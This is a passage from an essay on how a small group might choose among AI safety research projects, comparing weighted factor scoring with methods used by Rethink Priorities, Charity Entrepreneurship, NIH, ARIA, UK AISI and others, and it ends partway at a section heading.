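2. One or two trusted people in each relevant field looked at the top ideas and pointed out any that seemed especially promising or unpromising.
3. One researcher spent about 30 minutes on each of the top 30, using the same criteria, and another checked the reasoning.
4. One researcher chose 20 ideas to publish, leaving out sensitive ones, and picked a tentative top five.

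The whole exercise took about 100 hours. The criteria had changed since 2022. The team's web page, Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation*, lists five: potential impact, cost, downside risk, neglectedness and "pilotability", or how easily someone could try the idea on a small scale. Two minutes per idea leaves 24 seconds to score each criterion.

Eleven of the 20 published ideas were only about AI and five were only about biological risks. The top five included better cybersecurity at AI companies and programs to prepare people for careers in AI policy. The team warned that it would probably drop about 40% of the ideas after 5 to 10 more hours of work on each, as in the previous round. That would mean dropping about eight ideas after another 100 to 200 hours of work in total.

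This error rate is tolerable for a shortlist, because each published idea had taken only about five hours of work, but it would be much too high for a final choice. A group that committed six months to an idea at this stage would have about a 40% chance of working on something it would have rejected after a day's reading.

### One launch from 300 ideas

Ben Snodin, who led the team, wrote a retrospective at the end of 2023. By then the team had narrowed its focus to AI, partly because most of its best ideas were about AI and partly because growing public concern seemed to make AI work more tractable.

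| Stage | Number of ideas |
|---|---|
| Initial list | About 300 |
| Seriously considered | 19 |
| Taken to a search for founders | 4 |
| Outside launch in preparation | 1 |

The team also ran one AI advocacy project itself. Between April and December, the incubation work took about 2.5 staff-years, and the advocacy project took another 0.4. The team set aside about $65,000 to help start the outside project, which would prepare university students for careers in American AI policy. Its founders were due to begin in January 2024.

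That project closely resembles one of the published top five. In the entry on careers in AI policy, the team had suggested programs for people early in their careers, such as mentoring for undergraduates, and was particularly interested in the United States. So a process that began with two-minute scores gave a high rank to a project that somebody later started. None of the published ideas matches the advocacy project, but the team had kept some of its most promising ideas confidential.

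The team had planned to launch one project by the end of October, so it was about two months late. It dropped or fell behind on its other goals, which Snodin thought were quite ambitious. He estimated that five full-time people with similar skills would launch about two projects a year. Since he wrote before the outside project had started, his figures measure how many projects the team could launch but not how much good they did.

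The team nevertheless decided to stop looking for outside founders by default. Snodin gave three main reasons. Funding was harder to get than he had expected, AI projects were harder to incubate than other kinds, and there seemed to be fewer strong founders. Elsewhere in the post, he added that the weighted factor model "wasn't the best choice". When a commenter asked why, he gave four reasons:

- The results weren't very different from the team's initial intuitions.
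- The team understood little about each project when it filled in the scores.
- People at the center of the field have so much context that their views are very useful, even allowing for bias and groupthink.
- Deep knowledge of a project and its field is important for deciding what to do, if anything, and what kind of founder would suit it.

Snodin would have preferred to put more effort into understanding what those central people thought. As an alternative, he suggested developing expertise and contacts in one area, such as American AI policy, before considering specific projects.

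### How far this counts against the model

Snodin described most of his views in the post as low-confidence and his four reasons as an intuitive "hot take". Nobody put the same 300 ideas through a different process, so there is no way to tell whether another method would have found better ones.

His first reason is to be expected, because a score that takes 24 seconds is an intuition, and a table of such scores will mostly reproduce what the scorers already thought. The ranking could still have been good, but the team probably learned little from the model. Charity Entrepreneurship, which lists surprising conclusions among the benefits of its own model, required its researchers to look up answers to a set of questions before they scored, so their scores could include facts they hadn't known when they started.

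The second reason applies to any method that allows two minutes per idea. The team's members were generalists with one to five years of experience in work on existential risk, and they would have known just as little about each project if they had given it a single overall rating. Reading first would have helped. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Informed Consideration*, a guide to a less structured method, suggests spending 20 hours reading about a field and then one minute rating each of 300 ideas. Because the reading informs every rating, it adds only four minutes per idea.

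The third reason may have more to do with when the team consulted experts than with the model. The experts looked only at the top ideas, so if the three researchers underrated an idea in two minutes, probably no one who could have corrected them saw it. The team could have shown the experts the full list before scoring, or asked them which low-ranked ideas deserved another look.

Relying more heavily on central people risks groupthink. If every group asks the same people what to work on, many groups will choose the same projects, and ideas that those people have overlooked will stay neglected. Snodin acknowledged this risk but thought that the central people's extra knowledge more than made up for it. The team's experience doesn't show whether this is true.

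Scoring took about 10 hours if the researchers divided up the ideas, or 30 if all three scored every idea. Even 30 hours would be less than 1% of the total 2.5 staff-years, which is about 4,500 hours at 1,800 hours a year. A bad ranking wastes much more time later, when people investigate the wrong ideas. Snodin wrote in a footnote that the team had spent many hours on projects it eventually judged not good enough, and that ideas had needed much more work than expected.

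This is probably the retrospective's best evidence against the model, but it is hard to interpret because the team had expected to drop many ideas and didn't investigate a group of low-scoring ideas for comparison. The team could have picked five of the bottom 270 ideas at random and investigated them alongside the 30 that got a closer look. If those five had survived as often as the 30, the quick scores would have been close to useless.

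### Criteria that were missing

A better ranking might not have solved the team's main problems. Funders had a higher bar than Snodin expected and were especially skeptical of incubation. This affected nearly every idea for a new organization, regardless of its rank.

The shortage of founders is different, because some projects need rarer skills than others. Many of the AI projects needed founders who knew the field well, had good contacts in it, and cared enough about extreme risks to avoid doing harm. In its one full search, the team found few candidates with the knowledge of American policy careers that it wanted. (It also couldn't offer founders much financial security, which may have put off experienced people.)

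Neither set of criteria explicitly includes the availability of funding or founders. Charity Entrepreneurship's model from a few years earlier included questions about whether weak projects in a similar area were getting funded, how hard it would be to find people with the necessary skills, and whether founders would find the area intimidating. Missing criteria may have been a bigger problem for Rethink Priorities' model than the use of scores.

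The team also often considered projects that didn't need a new organization, such as a research agenda that an existing group could take on. With a yes-or-no question at the start, the team could have removed these from its list for founders or moved them to a separate list of ideas to pitch to existing groups.

Rethink Priorities had already suggested in its strategy document that the match between founder and project might matter as much as the choice of project. A team that ranks projects before it has founders can't score that match. The group of three can, but it gave team fit a weight of only 0.1. If its members think the match matters that much, they should consider raising the weight. Project A would rank first at any weight above 0.21.

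Snodin's difficulties with funding and founders mostly don't apply to a group choosing its next study. The Existential Security Team was looking for projects that other people would have to start and run, such as training programs, prize contests and a watchdog for biology laboratories. The group of three will do its own work and already has six months for it. His points about knowledge apply much more directly. If nobody in the group has worked on the theory of correction, its scores for C are only slightly better informed than the two-minute ones.

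### Why neglectedness scores run high

At least once, Snodin's team did what it thought was a fairly thorough investigation of an area, and there seemed to be a significant gap. The team was then surprised to find how many people were already working in the area. Afterwards, Snodin expected such areas to be less neglected than they first appeared.

Neglectedness scores tend to be too high because a search can easily miss a project that exists, especially if its team hasn't announced it yet, but will rarely turn up one that doesn't. Picking the ideas with the highest scores makes the problem worse, since an idea can score high just because the scorer doesn't know who is working on it.

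Other organizations were already working on some of the published ideas. Rethink Priorities suggested an ambitious database of AI incidents, but noted that one already existed and that several organizations were preparing others. It described training programs for alignment researchers as a relatively crowded area and named several of them, but included the idea because it saw room for different approaches.

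Project C has a 9 for neglectedness. An afternoon's search could show that this is too high but couldn't confirm it, so the group should also ask two or three people in the field who else is working on the problem or about to start. Suppose the group still sees a one-in-three chance that it has missed a serious competitor, which would lower the score to 5. The expected score is then about 7.7 (2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 5), which reduces C's total from 6.9 to 6.63, barely ahead of D's 6.6. D's neglectedness score may need a similar correction, since another team could be running the same replication.

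### Charity Entrepreneurship's four methods

Charity Entrepreneurship has used weighted factor models for longer, in fields that mostly have better data. They were its main way of comparing ideas for new charities until its 2019/2020 research process, when they became one of four methods. The others were cost-effectiveness analysis, expert interviews, and "informed consideration", in which a researcher reads widely without a fixed list of questions and then makes an overall judgement.

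Charity Entrepreneurship expected the model to have a quarter to a half of the influence on its final conclusions, depending on the idea and the field, and informed consideration to have a tenth to a fifth. The organization thought a researcher working without set questions could too easily collect evidence for a view they already held, or give too much weight to personal experience. For example, someone who thinks an activity has a 10% chance of success should hardly change their mind after one failed attempt, but people often do.

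The model had six stated flaws, which Charity Entrepreneurship listed in order of importance:

1. Few people use it in this formal way, so there are few established norms, and there may be a good reason why others avoid it.
2. Its questions and weights are fixed, so it doesn't adapt well to different ideas.
3. Researchers spend time on questions that hardly matter for a particular idea and may miss something important that applies to only one idea.
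4. It takes a lot of time to design before any research begins.
5. Its numbers can make soft judgements look objective.
6. It can be hard to trace a final score back to the questions and evidence behind it.

The first flaw seems an odd choice for the top of the list. Governments and companies have long used similar models, and an unusual method isn't necessarily a bad one. The second and third flaws are more serious for AI safety research, where projects can differ from each other more than health programs do. Asking which developer would use a result is useful for judging a benchmark but not very informative for a theorem.

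These models are only partly transparent. Anyone who disagrees with a result can find the score they dispute, but may not see the reasoning behind it, because one score can summarize 20 questions and a week of reading. A sentence beside each score explaining the main reason for it would fix much of this.

The time spent on the model varied a lot between stages:

| Stage in 2019/2020 | Total time per idea | Time on the model |
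|---|---|---|
| First sort | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Prioritization | 2 hours | 2 hours for animal welfare, none in other fields |
| Full report | 80 hours | 20 hours |

In the full reports, the 80 hours were divided equally among the four methods. Researchers were to spend 16 hours on the model before building a cost-effectiveness analysis and four more afterwards.

For the two-hour stage, Charity Entrepreneurship decided that half an hour on each method would add little to the first sort, so it picked one method for each field. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Prioritizing Ideas* gives the reasons:

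- Animal welfare got the weighted factor model, because experts were fairly divided and there were few hard data for a cost-effectiveness analysis. It also made comparison with the previous year's ideas easier.
- Family planning got expert interviews, because experts there agreed more.
- Mental health got cost-effectiveness analysis, because the organization expected large differences between programs and few existing estimates that it could use.
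- Health policy got informed consideration, because the ideas were too complex and varied for fixed questions.

By this reasoning, a weighted factor model suits AI safety in some respects, since experts disagree and hard data are scarce. Relying on expert views, as Snodin prefers, works best where experts mostly agree. But safety projects are also complex and varied, which was the argument against using the model for health policy. A group can probably ask the same questions about six experiments on the same kind of language model, but to compare an experiment, a benchmark, a theory project and a replication, it will need some questions that apply to only one of them.

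### How the process works now

Charity Entrepreneurship has since used the model for a narrower purpose. Its *Our Research Process 2021-2022* has researchers spend half an hour per idea on what might limit a charity or make it hard to run, and doesn't mention scores at that step. *Our Research Process 2023-2024* replaces this with a 15-minute weighted factor model called "paths to failure", in which each team member separately scores each idea on factors that might prevent it from becoming a successful charity.

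The process as a whole has these main stages:

| Stage | Ideas remaining at the end | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting ideas | 150–400 | About 50 |
| Quick prioritization, with two independent ratings | About 50 | About 120 |
| Evidence, paths to failure and rough cost-effectiveness | About 15 | About 130 |
| Expert interviews and main uncertainties | About 10 | About 150 |
| Deep research | 2–4 | 700–900 |

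In the third stage, the model takes 15 minutes per idea, assessing the evidence takes 40, and rough estimates of cost-effectiveness take 30. The model is used to find reasons an idea might fail, and separate steps assess how much good the idea would do if it worked.

Charity Entrepreneurship spends about 250 hours narrowing its initial list to 15 ideas. Rethink Priorities spent about 100 hours narrowing a list of similar length to 20. In Charity Entrepreneurship's next, more thorough stage, researchers interview at least one expert about each remaining idea, identify up to six considerations that could rule it out, and spend an hour and a half on each consideration. This takes about 10 hours per idea and rules out about a third of them. Rethink Priorities expected to rule out a similar share of its published list after spending 5 to 10 hours on each idea.

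The current training guide from Ambitious Impact (AIM), which now runs Charity Entrepreneurship, says that choosing countries is one of AIM's main uses of weighted factor models. A researcher working on salt reduction, for example, might score every country on its burden of heart disease and how much salt people eat, to find 10 or 20 that a new charity should look into. The tool suits this task because there are many options, international datasets cover most of them, and someone will investigate the top countries further before deciding.

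The guide has practical advice on time and uncertainty. In the salt example, the researcher Morgan Fairless gave himself only two hours to build a measure of each country's existing salt policies. He wasn't sure whether rich countries belonged on the list, so he added a switch that lets users leave them out. A research group could add a similar switch for a requirement it is unsure about, such as whether a project must produce a paper within six months.

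Another piece of Ambitious Impact's advice would be risky for research projects. After converting its data to z-scores, it replaces missing entries with 0, the column average. That is reasonable when a country happens to be missing from a dataset, but research projects often lack information because nobody has worked out how to do them. Suppose nobody had estimated C's chance of success, so the group filled in its tractability score with 8, the average of the other three. C's total would rise from 6.9 to 8.7, far ahead of every other project.

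For the final choice between charity ideas, the researchers summarize their findings in a spreadsheet with no weights or total. The guide especially recommends this simpler format for important decisions where the spreadsheet is the only tool, for comparisons of perhaps 15 options instead of 100, and for cases where a single number would lose valuable information. A choice between four research projects fits this description well.

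AIM says in a short statement that a recommended idea must meet a high bar across its criteria. After weighing the costs and benefits, the decision-making team can still recommend an idea that does much better on some criteria than on others. Strengths can therefore partly make up for weaknesses, but the team judges how much in each case. Ideas can also come from trusted collaborators or program applicants instead of the long list.

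### Why the charity case transfers only in part

Charity Entrepreneurship works mostly on health and animal welfare. *AIM*, a profile by the effective-giving organization Giving What We Can, lists Charity Entrepreneurship's areas as global health and development, mental health, family planning, animal welfare and "meta" topics. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research* groups past reports under animal welfare and under global health and development.

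In health, researchers can often look up randomized trials of similar programs, and they can compare an idea with charities whose cost-effectiveness others have estimated. Charity Entrepreneurship wants health policy ideas to be five times as cost-effective as the top charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. AI safety has no comparable benchmark, because nobody has measured how much a typical safety paper reduces the risk of catastrophe.

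When Charity Entrepreneurship reduced the model's role, it could rely more on trials and cost estimates. A safety group that drops its model may have little to replace it with except expert opinion and its own judgement. Charity Entrepreneurship's experience is therefore a better argument for adding other methods than for abandoning scores. The closest parallel to AI safety is its work on animals, where it kept the model for the two-hour stage because the evidence was thin.

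The research process led to the launch of those 50 organizations, but the weighted factor model was only one of several methods used. In 2019/2020, Charity Entrepreneurship hoped to learn which of four methods best predicted its own final conclusions. That method could save time by reaching the same answer sooner, but the comparison wouldn't show whether the answer was right, since all four methods could share the same mistake.

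### A safety list without scores

O'Brien and colleagues' survey scored whole areas of safety research. Michael Dickens took a different approach in a 2025 report on the AI safety landscape, which Rethink Priorities commissioned. For each project idea, he explained how it might help, named organizations already working on it where he could, and usually listed pros and cons. He then picked four top ideas and presented them in no particular order:

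- talking to policymakers about existential risk from AI
- writing legislation to reduce that risk
- persuading AI companies to train their models to consider animal welfare
- developing or evaluating plans to make advanced AI go well for animals

Dickens made his most important choices before he had a list of projects to compare. He spent three months on the report and began by narrowing it to two areas, advocacy about existential risk and the effects of advanced AI on animals. He mostly left out technical safety research because it already had much more funding than policy work and because other people were better placed to find its gaps. Using a weighted factor model would not have tested these choices, since it can compare only the projects someone has put in the table.

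Written pros and cons can include a worry that applies to only one idea. For example, one argument against the animal welfare training was that it depends on current alignment methods, which Dickens doubts will work on superintelligent AI. A shared set of criteria could easily miss such a worry, which was the third flaw on Charity Entrepreneurship's list. But written pros and cons don't show how much each point counted. A reader who is more optimistic about current alignment methods can tell that the idea should rank higher, but not how much higher.

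Dickens did use numbers for some individual comparisons. In one simplified example, he supposed that there are 10 kinds of safety work, each worth one point, and that the discussion site LessWrong makes each of them 20% better. LessWrong is then worth two points, so well-directed policy work worth five points is the better investment. These quantities are made up, but a reader can see that LessWrong would be the better investment if it improved each kind of work by more than 50%.

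Dickens also thought that at least one or two of the ideas outside his top four probably belonged in it, but he didn't know which ones.

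## Structured comparison without a total score

A group can score its projects on every criterion without adding up the scores. At several large research funders, reviewers score the criteria separately and then judge each proposal as a whole. Other methods compare the projects directly with each other, or compare forecasts of a single outcome.

### Looking for proposals that spike

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, asks reviewers for part of its Safeguarded AI program to score each criterion and also the proposal as a whole. The final scores show the reviewer's overall view and are "not numerical sums or averages". ARIA expects proposals to "spike", meaning they do very well on some criteria and less well on others. ARIA (2024) uses the same wording in the general process for its programs.

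At least three experts besides the program director assess each proposal in the first phase, but none of them can advance or reject it. The director reads their scores, discusses the proposals with them and then puts together a portfolio of projects. Because no formula determines the selection, the director has to justify each choice to colleagues at a selection meeting before ARIA's chief executive approves the list.

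Project C, the theoretical work on correction, has the most uneven scores in the group's table, with 10 for importance, 9 for neglectedness and 2 for tractability. A reviewer at a funder like ARIA could call the project outstanding without saying how many points of importance make up for a 20% chance of success.

But ARIA is choosing a portfolio. If it funded five independent projects like C, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded. The group can do only one project, so if it chose C, it would have an 80% chance of not getting its planned result. It therefore has less reason than ARIA to favor spikes.

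The group would also no longer be able to trace a disagreement to a number. Suppose two members give C identical scores on every criterion, but one rates it 8 overall and the other 4. They must be making different trade-offs, which the table doesn't show. Each member should write a sentence explaining their overall score, preferably before hearing anyone else's.

### A cap set by importance

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives its reviewers more guidance on how to reach an overall score. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which covers most research project grants with deadlines since January 25, 2025, groups five older criteria into three factors. On NIH's nine-point scale, reviewers give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigor and feasibility. They rate expertise and resources only as sufficient or not, and explain any gap. NIH chose this yes-or-no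 rating to reduce the influence of reputation.

The group could treat team fit in the same way. Its members scored 9 for fit with project B and 5 for fit with project C, which lowers C's total by 0.4 points relative to B's. If they can do both projects, a yes-or-no rating would remove that difference.

In a reviewer guide, NIH (2025) tells reviewers to use the importance score as a limit on how good the overall score can be, rather than average it with the score for rigor and feasibility. The other factors can leave the overall score at that limit or make it worse, because a strong method can't make an unimportant project important. In training slides, NIH (2025) adds that a gap in expertise doesn't automatically make an application low-impact, so reviewers have to judge how much the gap matters.

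A weighted sum has no such limit. In the group's table, project D scores 5 for importance but 6.6 overall, because it is easy and fairly neglected. A rough imitation of the NIH rule would cap each total at the project's importance score:

| Project | Importance | Weighted sum | Capped total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: theory of correction | 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 (1st) |
| A: written reasoning | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 (2nd) |
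| B: grader-gaming benchmark | 6 | 6.3 | 6.0 (3rd) |
| D: interpretability replication | 5 | 6.6 | 5.0 (4th) |

D falls from second place to last. C stays first, although an NIH reviewer might lower its score for feasibility by more than the weighted sum does. C would have to lose more than three points from its limit of 10 to fall below the best score A could get.

This makes C's importance score even more influential than it was in the sum. NIH tells reviewers to judge the importance of the proposed research, assuming it succeeds, rather than that of the field. If the group narrowed C to a single result about a simplified agent and gave that result a 6, C could no longer score above 6 overall.

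### Which criterion drives the overall score

Reviewers may not weigh the criteria as they are told to, or as they think they do. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) used regression to examine 123,707 applications for NIH's main type of research grant from 2010 to 2013, when reviewers scored all five of the older criteria. Regression can also infer a small group's weights from its past choices.

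The score for approach, which covers the research plan and methods, was the main predictor of both the overall score and funding. Significance came next. Approach was also the criterion on which applications differed most:

| Criterion | Average score (1 is best) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Innovation | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Significance | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Investigators | 2.3 | 1.0 |
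| Environment | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Even if reviewers had weighted every criterion equally, the approach scores would have separated the applications more than the scores on other criteria did. Most applicants scored well on investigators and environment, so replacing those scores with a yes-or-no rating probably discards little information.

Career awards at the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, showed a similar pattern. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* found that research plan scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the overall score, compared with 0.49 for environment scores.

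Separate scores can also help show where bias enters. *NIH peer review* found that criterion scores completely accounted for racial disparities in overall scores. The final holistic step therefore didn't seem to add to those disparities, although the criterion scores could be biased.

In its January 2026 *Reviewer Guide*, NIH calls importance the primary driver of the overall score and asks reviewers to explain if they weighted the factors differently from their colleagues. Under the five older criteria, NIH told reviewers that no formula determined the overall score and that they should weigh the criteria as appropriate for each application. Varying the weights this way can be sensible, but it also lets a reviewer excuse a weakness in one proposal and penalize it in another. Shifting weights of this kind performed poorly in Yu and Kuncel's study of job candidates.

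If the group's members behave like the reviewers in these studies, C may do badly even though they say importance matters most. They can check this by comparing their overall rankings with the separate columns. A member whose overall ranking is close to D, B, A, C, the order on tractability, is probably judging mainly by that criterion and should consider whether they meant to.

### Two calls for safety research

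The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for judging whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether its team and budget are likely to deliver. An application has to pass all five, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). When asked which criterion mattered most for the shortlist, UK AISI replied that it evaluates applications at this early stage holistically. It gave no weights and said that some funders in the coalition might apply their own scoring methods.

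UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so most of the selection happened at the first stage, based on short descriptions. Shortlisted applicants then spent a few weeks improving their proposals with a UK AISI researcher. That researcher did not sit on the final panel, because someone who helps write a proposal may become an advocate for it.

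Requiring a pass on every criterion sets a minimum for each of the five, which disadvantages proposals that are strong on some criteria and weak on others, as ARIA expects proposals to be. C would risk failing on feasibility, since under the guidance a project should have a realistic way to reach its goals on time. Being theoretical wouldn't count against it, because UK AISI has no preference between theory and experiments. D could also fail, because it is a replication and the guidance calls for work that goes beyond incremental improvements. The top two projects in the group's additive ranking might therefore both be rejected, although a few weeks of help with narrowing C could save it.

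Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described no scoring formula in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered about $40 million for technical safety research. The funder listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favorites, and warned that three would face a high bar. Applicants began with a 300-word submission. For a small grant, more information and a short video call would usually be enough for a decision, while larger grants needed further discussion of the funder's biggest concerns.

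Open Philanthropy therefore did much of its prioritizing before anyone applied. It acknowledged that its list favored areas its evaluators knew well and wasn't meant to identify the most important areas objectively. A is close to a favorite topic, hidden meanings in models' written reasoning. C could count as theory about how models generalize, which had no special mark, or as a new approach to aligning superintelligence, which faced the high bar. C's chances would depend partly on how the group described it.

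One of the organization's grantmakers has written that he has no spreadsheet for converting a grant's details into an amount of catastrophic risk reduced, and that he wouldn't trust the results if he had one. He relies on intuitions developed over two years of making grants. His doubts also apply to the importance scores in a weighted factor model. The model doesn't claim to estimate risk reduction, but anyone who gives C a 10 for importance is making a vaguer version of that estimate.

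### Saying how many times better

A group can estimate how many times as valuable one project is as another, instead of scoring each one. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers to do this for nine grants. He had previously used a rubric to value one researcher's output, but this time he chose people whose judgement he trusted and who already knew something about AI safety and the funder.

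They estimated how much difference each grant had made in hindsight, compared with what would have happened without it. They gave ranges, such as "1 to 10 times as valuable", that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. The procedure had several steps:

1. Each researcher compared pairs of grants in an app, which turned the answers into a value for every grant.
2. They also built a tree of comparisons. They compared grants in the same category with a reference grant, and compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher.
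3. After seeing both sets of results, they gave a best guess.
4. They discussed their disagreements for an hour, then divided about 100 points among the grants as a final estimate.

Not everyone completed every step. One researcher used only the app before the discussion, and another read the notes instead of attending.

Sempere was surprised by how inconsistent individual researchers were. In many cases, the ranges one person gave for the same grant in the first two steps didn't overlap. This would happen, for example, if a grant's value was between 10 and 100 in the app and between 500 and 1,000 in the tree.

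After the discussion, the researchers' ranges mostly overlapped, but this is weak evidence of agreement. For one grant, a researcher gave a final range of 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost anything. Two others gave ranges that overlapped only between 48 and 54. Sempere considered the convergence a weak positive sign of accuracy, but noted that social pressure could also have caused it.

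Many of the researchers gave most of the value to a single grant and thought several others were close to worthless. Before the discussion, one of them assigned 71% of the total value to a grant for research on AI governance at Oxford, 3.3 times as much as to the runner-up. They also disagreed about how much harm grants could do, which was a technical problem because Sempere's method of averaging couldn't handle negative values.

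He concluded that the method might be useful for quick evaluations, for minor decisions and for finding disagreements. For important decisions, he preferred to model how a project would have its effect, step by step. He illustrated this with the Oxford grant's recipient, GovAI, using these rough guesses:

- a 12% chance that someone builds human-level AI before 2030
- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, if so
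- a 90% chance that the AI company DeepMind builds it, if so
- an increase from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well, thanks to GovAI

Sempere estimated a reduction in existential risk of about 0.081 percentage points, but the steps as written give 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.16 percentage points, twice as much. He seems to have multiplied by the initial 50% as well. This supports his argument for writing out the steps, since nobody could have found such a mistake in a bare judgement that one grant was worth 3.3 times another. His second attempt, using ranges instead of single numbers, gave 0.52 percentage points. One commenter thought the estimate was too optimistic and pointed out that it omitted what they saw as GovAI's main contribution, bringing people into the field.

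Project C has about a 20% chance of producing its planned result, and project D has about a 90% chance. If a failed project is worth nothing, C is the better choice when its success would be worth more than 4.5 times as much as D's (0.9 / 0.2). Suppose the group also thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody else would do C in time, and a 60% chance that nobody else would do D. The threshold then falls to 3, because (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.9) = 3.

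Nobody designed the importance scale to measure ratios, so scores of 10 and 5 don't show that one result is worth only twice as much as the other. A member who thinks a theorem about correction would be worth 20 replications can say so directly, and C then wins easily. The group would still need to ask why the number is 20 and not 4, and Sempere's preferred method would help answer that.

### Choosing between pairs

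In pairwise ranking, each member only has to choose the better of two projects at a time. With *n* projects there are *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 pairs, so the group's four projects need six choices and ten projects need 45. At a minute per choice, ten projects would take each member 45 minutes. The simplest way to get a ranking is to count how many times each project is chosen.

A member can make fewer comparisons by inserting projects one at a time into a ranked list, comparing each new project with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, until its place is found. For ten projects this takes at most 25 choices. Finding only the winner takes nine, since each choice eliminates one project. But these shortcuts rely on people's choices being consistent. Someone might prefer C to D because it is more important, D to A because it is easier, and A to C because C seems too risky.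 Comparing every pair reveals such a circle, while a shortcut may miss it.

Comparing the projects criterion by criterion doesn't settle the choices in the group's table, because in all six pairs each project scores higher on exactly two of the four criteria. Project C, for example, scores higher than every other project on importance and neglectedness but lower on tractability and team fit. Members still have to decide which differences matter more, and they may decide differently for each pair.

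C's result also depends on how the group combines its members' choices. Suppose they rank the projects as in the earlier example of averaging ranks:

| Member | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | D | A | B |
| Second | C | D | B | A |
| Third | A | D | B | C |

By majority vote, C beats every other project two to one. But if the group counts how many of the members' individual choices each project wins, C and D tie with six each, because the third member's low opinion of C counts as much as the others' high opinions.

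Adding a fifth project can break this tie, even if no one intends it to. If the first two members rank the new project last and the third ranks it just above C, D wins nine choices and C wins eight, which is another rank reversal. C still beats D two to one in a direct vote, so the group should look at that vote when the counts are close.

Pairwise choices don't need anchored scales or weights, and most people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score each one. However, pairwise choices don't record how strong a preference is. The first member might think C is slightly better than D, while the third might think D is a waste of six months. Asking "how many times better?" would reveal this difference, but some of Sempere's participants found such comparisons painful and preferred dividing up 100 points.

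### One forecast question for every project

A group can also choose one outcome it cares about and forecast how much each project would change the chance of that outcome. In 2026, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool tried this on 18 AI safety projects seeking funding. The company asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor would take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work.

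The wording had to be more specific for each project. For ControlAI, a campaign group, the question was whether 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the United States would be listed as supporters of its campaign statements. For Transluce, which builds tools for evaluating AI models, it was whether two leading AI companies or government safety institutes would document that they had used its tools in official evaluations.

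The forecaster estimated each probability three times, assuming a donor gave nothing, part of the amount requested, or all of it. If the donor gave nothing, other donors could still fund the project. The difference between the estimates is meant to show the effect of the donation. A single forecast for a funded project wouldn't show this, because donors tend to pick projects that already look likely to succeed.

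The table shows five of the 18 projects. The last column, which wasn't part of the original results, is the gain divided by the amount requested.

| Project | Amount requested | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation | Gain in points | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Understanding Trust | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 7.6 |
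| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20.0 |
| Forethought | $2,900,000 | 12% | 21% | 9 | 0.3 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |

The Tarbell Center is the most likely to reach its outcome and gains the least from the donation. ControlAI has the largest gain of all 18 projects, but AI Safety Camp gains over six times as much per dollar.

These comparisons depend heavily on where the company set each threshold. If ControlAI had needed 400 parliamentarians instead of 250, all its numbers would have changed. The company warned that the outcomes differ in impact and that the ranking doesn't show which projects are most worthy. It also left out projects that didn't fit the question, such as community spaces. Since the deadline is the end of 2028, nobody can check the forecasts yet.

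This method is appealing because the group can eventually check its answers against what happened, which it can't do with a score of 7 for importance. The group also has to say who would use a result. The group could ask whether, within two years, an AI company or government institute will change a test, a training method or a rule because of the project.

C would probably do badly. It has only a 20% chance of producing its planned result, so it can't add much more than 20 percentage points to the chance of such a change, unless people would act on a partial result. Project B has about an 80% chance of producing a benchmark. If a developer would then have more than a 25% chance of using it, B beats C even if someone would be certain to act on C's theorem. Two years is also a short time for a theorem to affect how companies train models. Understanding Trust, which is also theoretical, is probably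 the closest of the 18 projects to C, and its gain was 11 points.

The question also leaves out importance, and C's score of 10 there was most of its appeal. A small change to one company's tests counts as much as a change that makes every future model easier to correct.

Neglectedness can also drop out of the comparison. If the group asks only whether someone will act on *its own* work, the chance without the project is zero for all four projects, even though another team may be about to run the same replication as D. The group should instead ask whether someone will act on the result, whoever produces it, and compare the chance if the group does the project with the chance if it doesn't. C would then get some credit because few others are working on its problem.

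## Whether scores predict which projects turn out well

No published study appears to have compared AI safety projects' early scores in a weighted factor model with their later results. Snodin's retrospective on Rethink Priorities comes closest, but the team didn't follow up the ideas that scored badly. The most relevant evidence comes from medicine, inventions, company research and grant review, where outcomes are easier to observe.

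### Formulas against judgement

Dawes's five comparisons are part of a large body of research on whether people or formulas combine the same information better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled such studies of human health and behavior. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average, but they did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

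On this evidence, adding up a table of scores is a reasonable default. But in health and behavior, researchers can observe the outcomes of many similar cases, so a statistician can often fit the weights to past patients. The group of three can't do that. It also can't rely on Dawes's finding that the choice of weights hardly matters, because the projects in its table that score higher on importance tend to score lower on tractability.

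These studies also provide little information about where the scores come from. If a member's 2 for project C's tractability is wrong, the error will affect both the formula's result and an overall verdict based on the same table. A member who judges C as a whole may also know something that fits in none of the four columns, such as that a strong team quietly gave up on the same theorem last year.

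### A checklist for inventions

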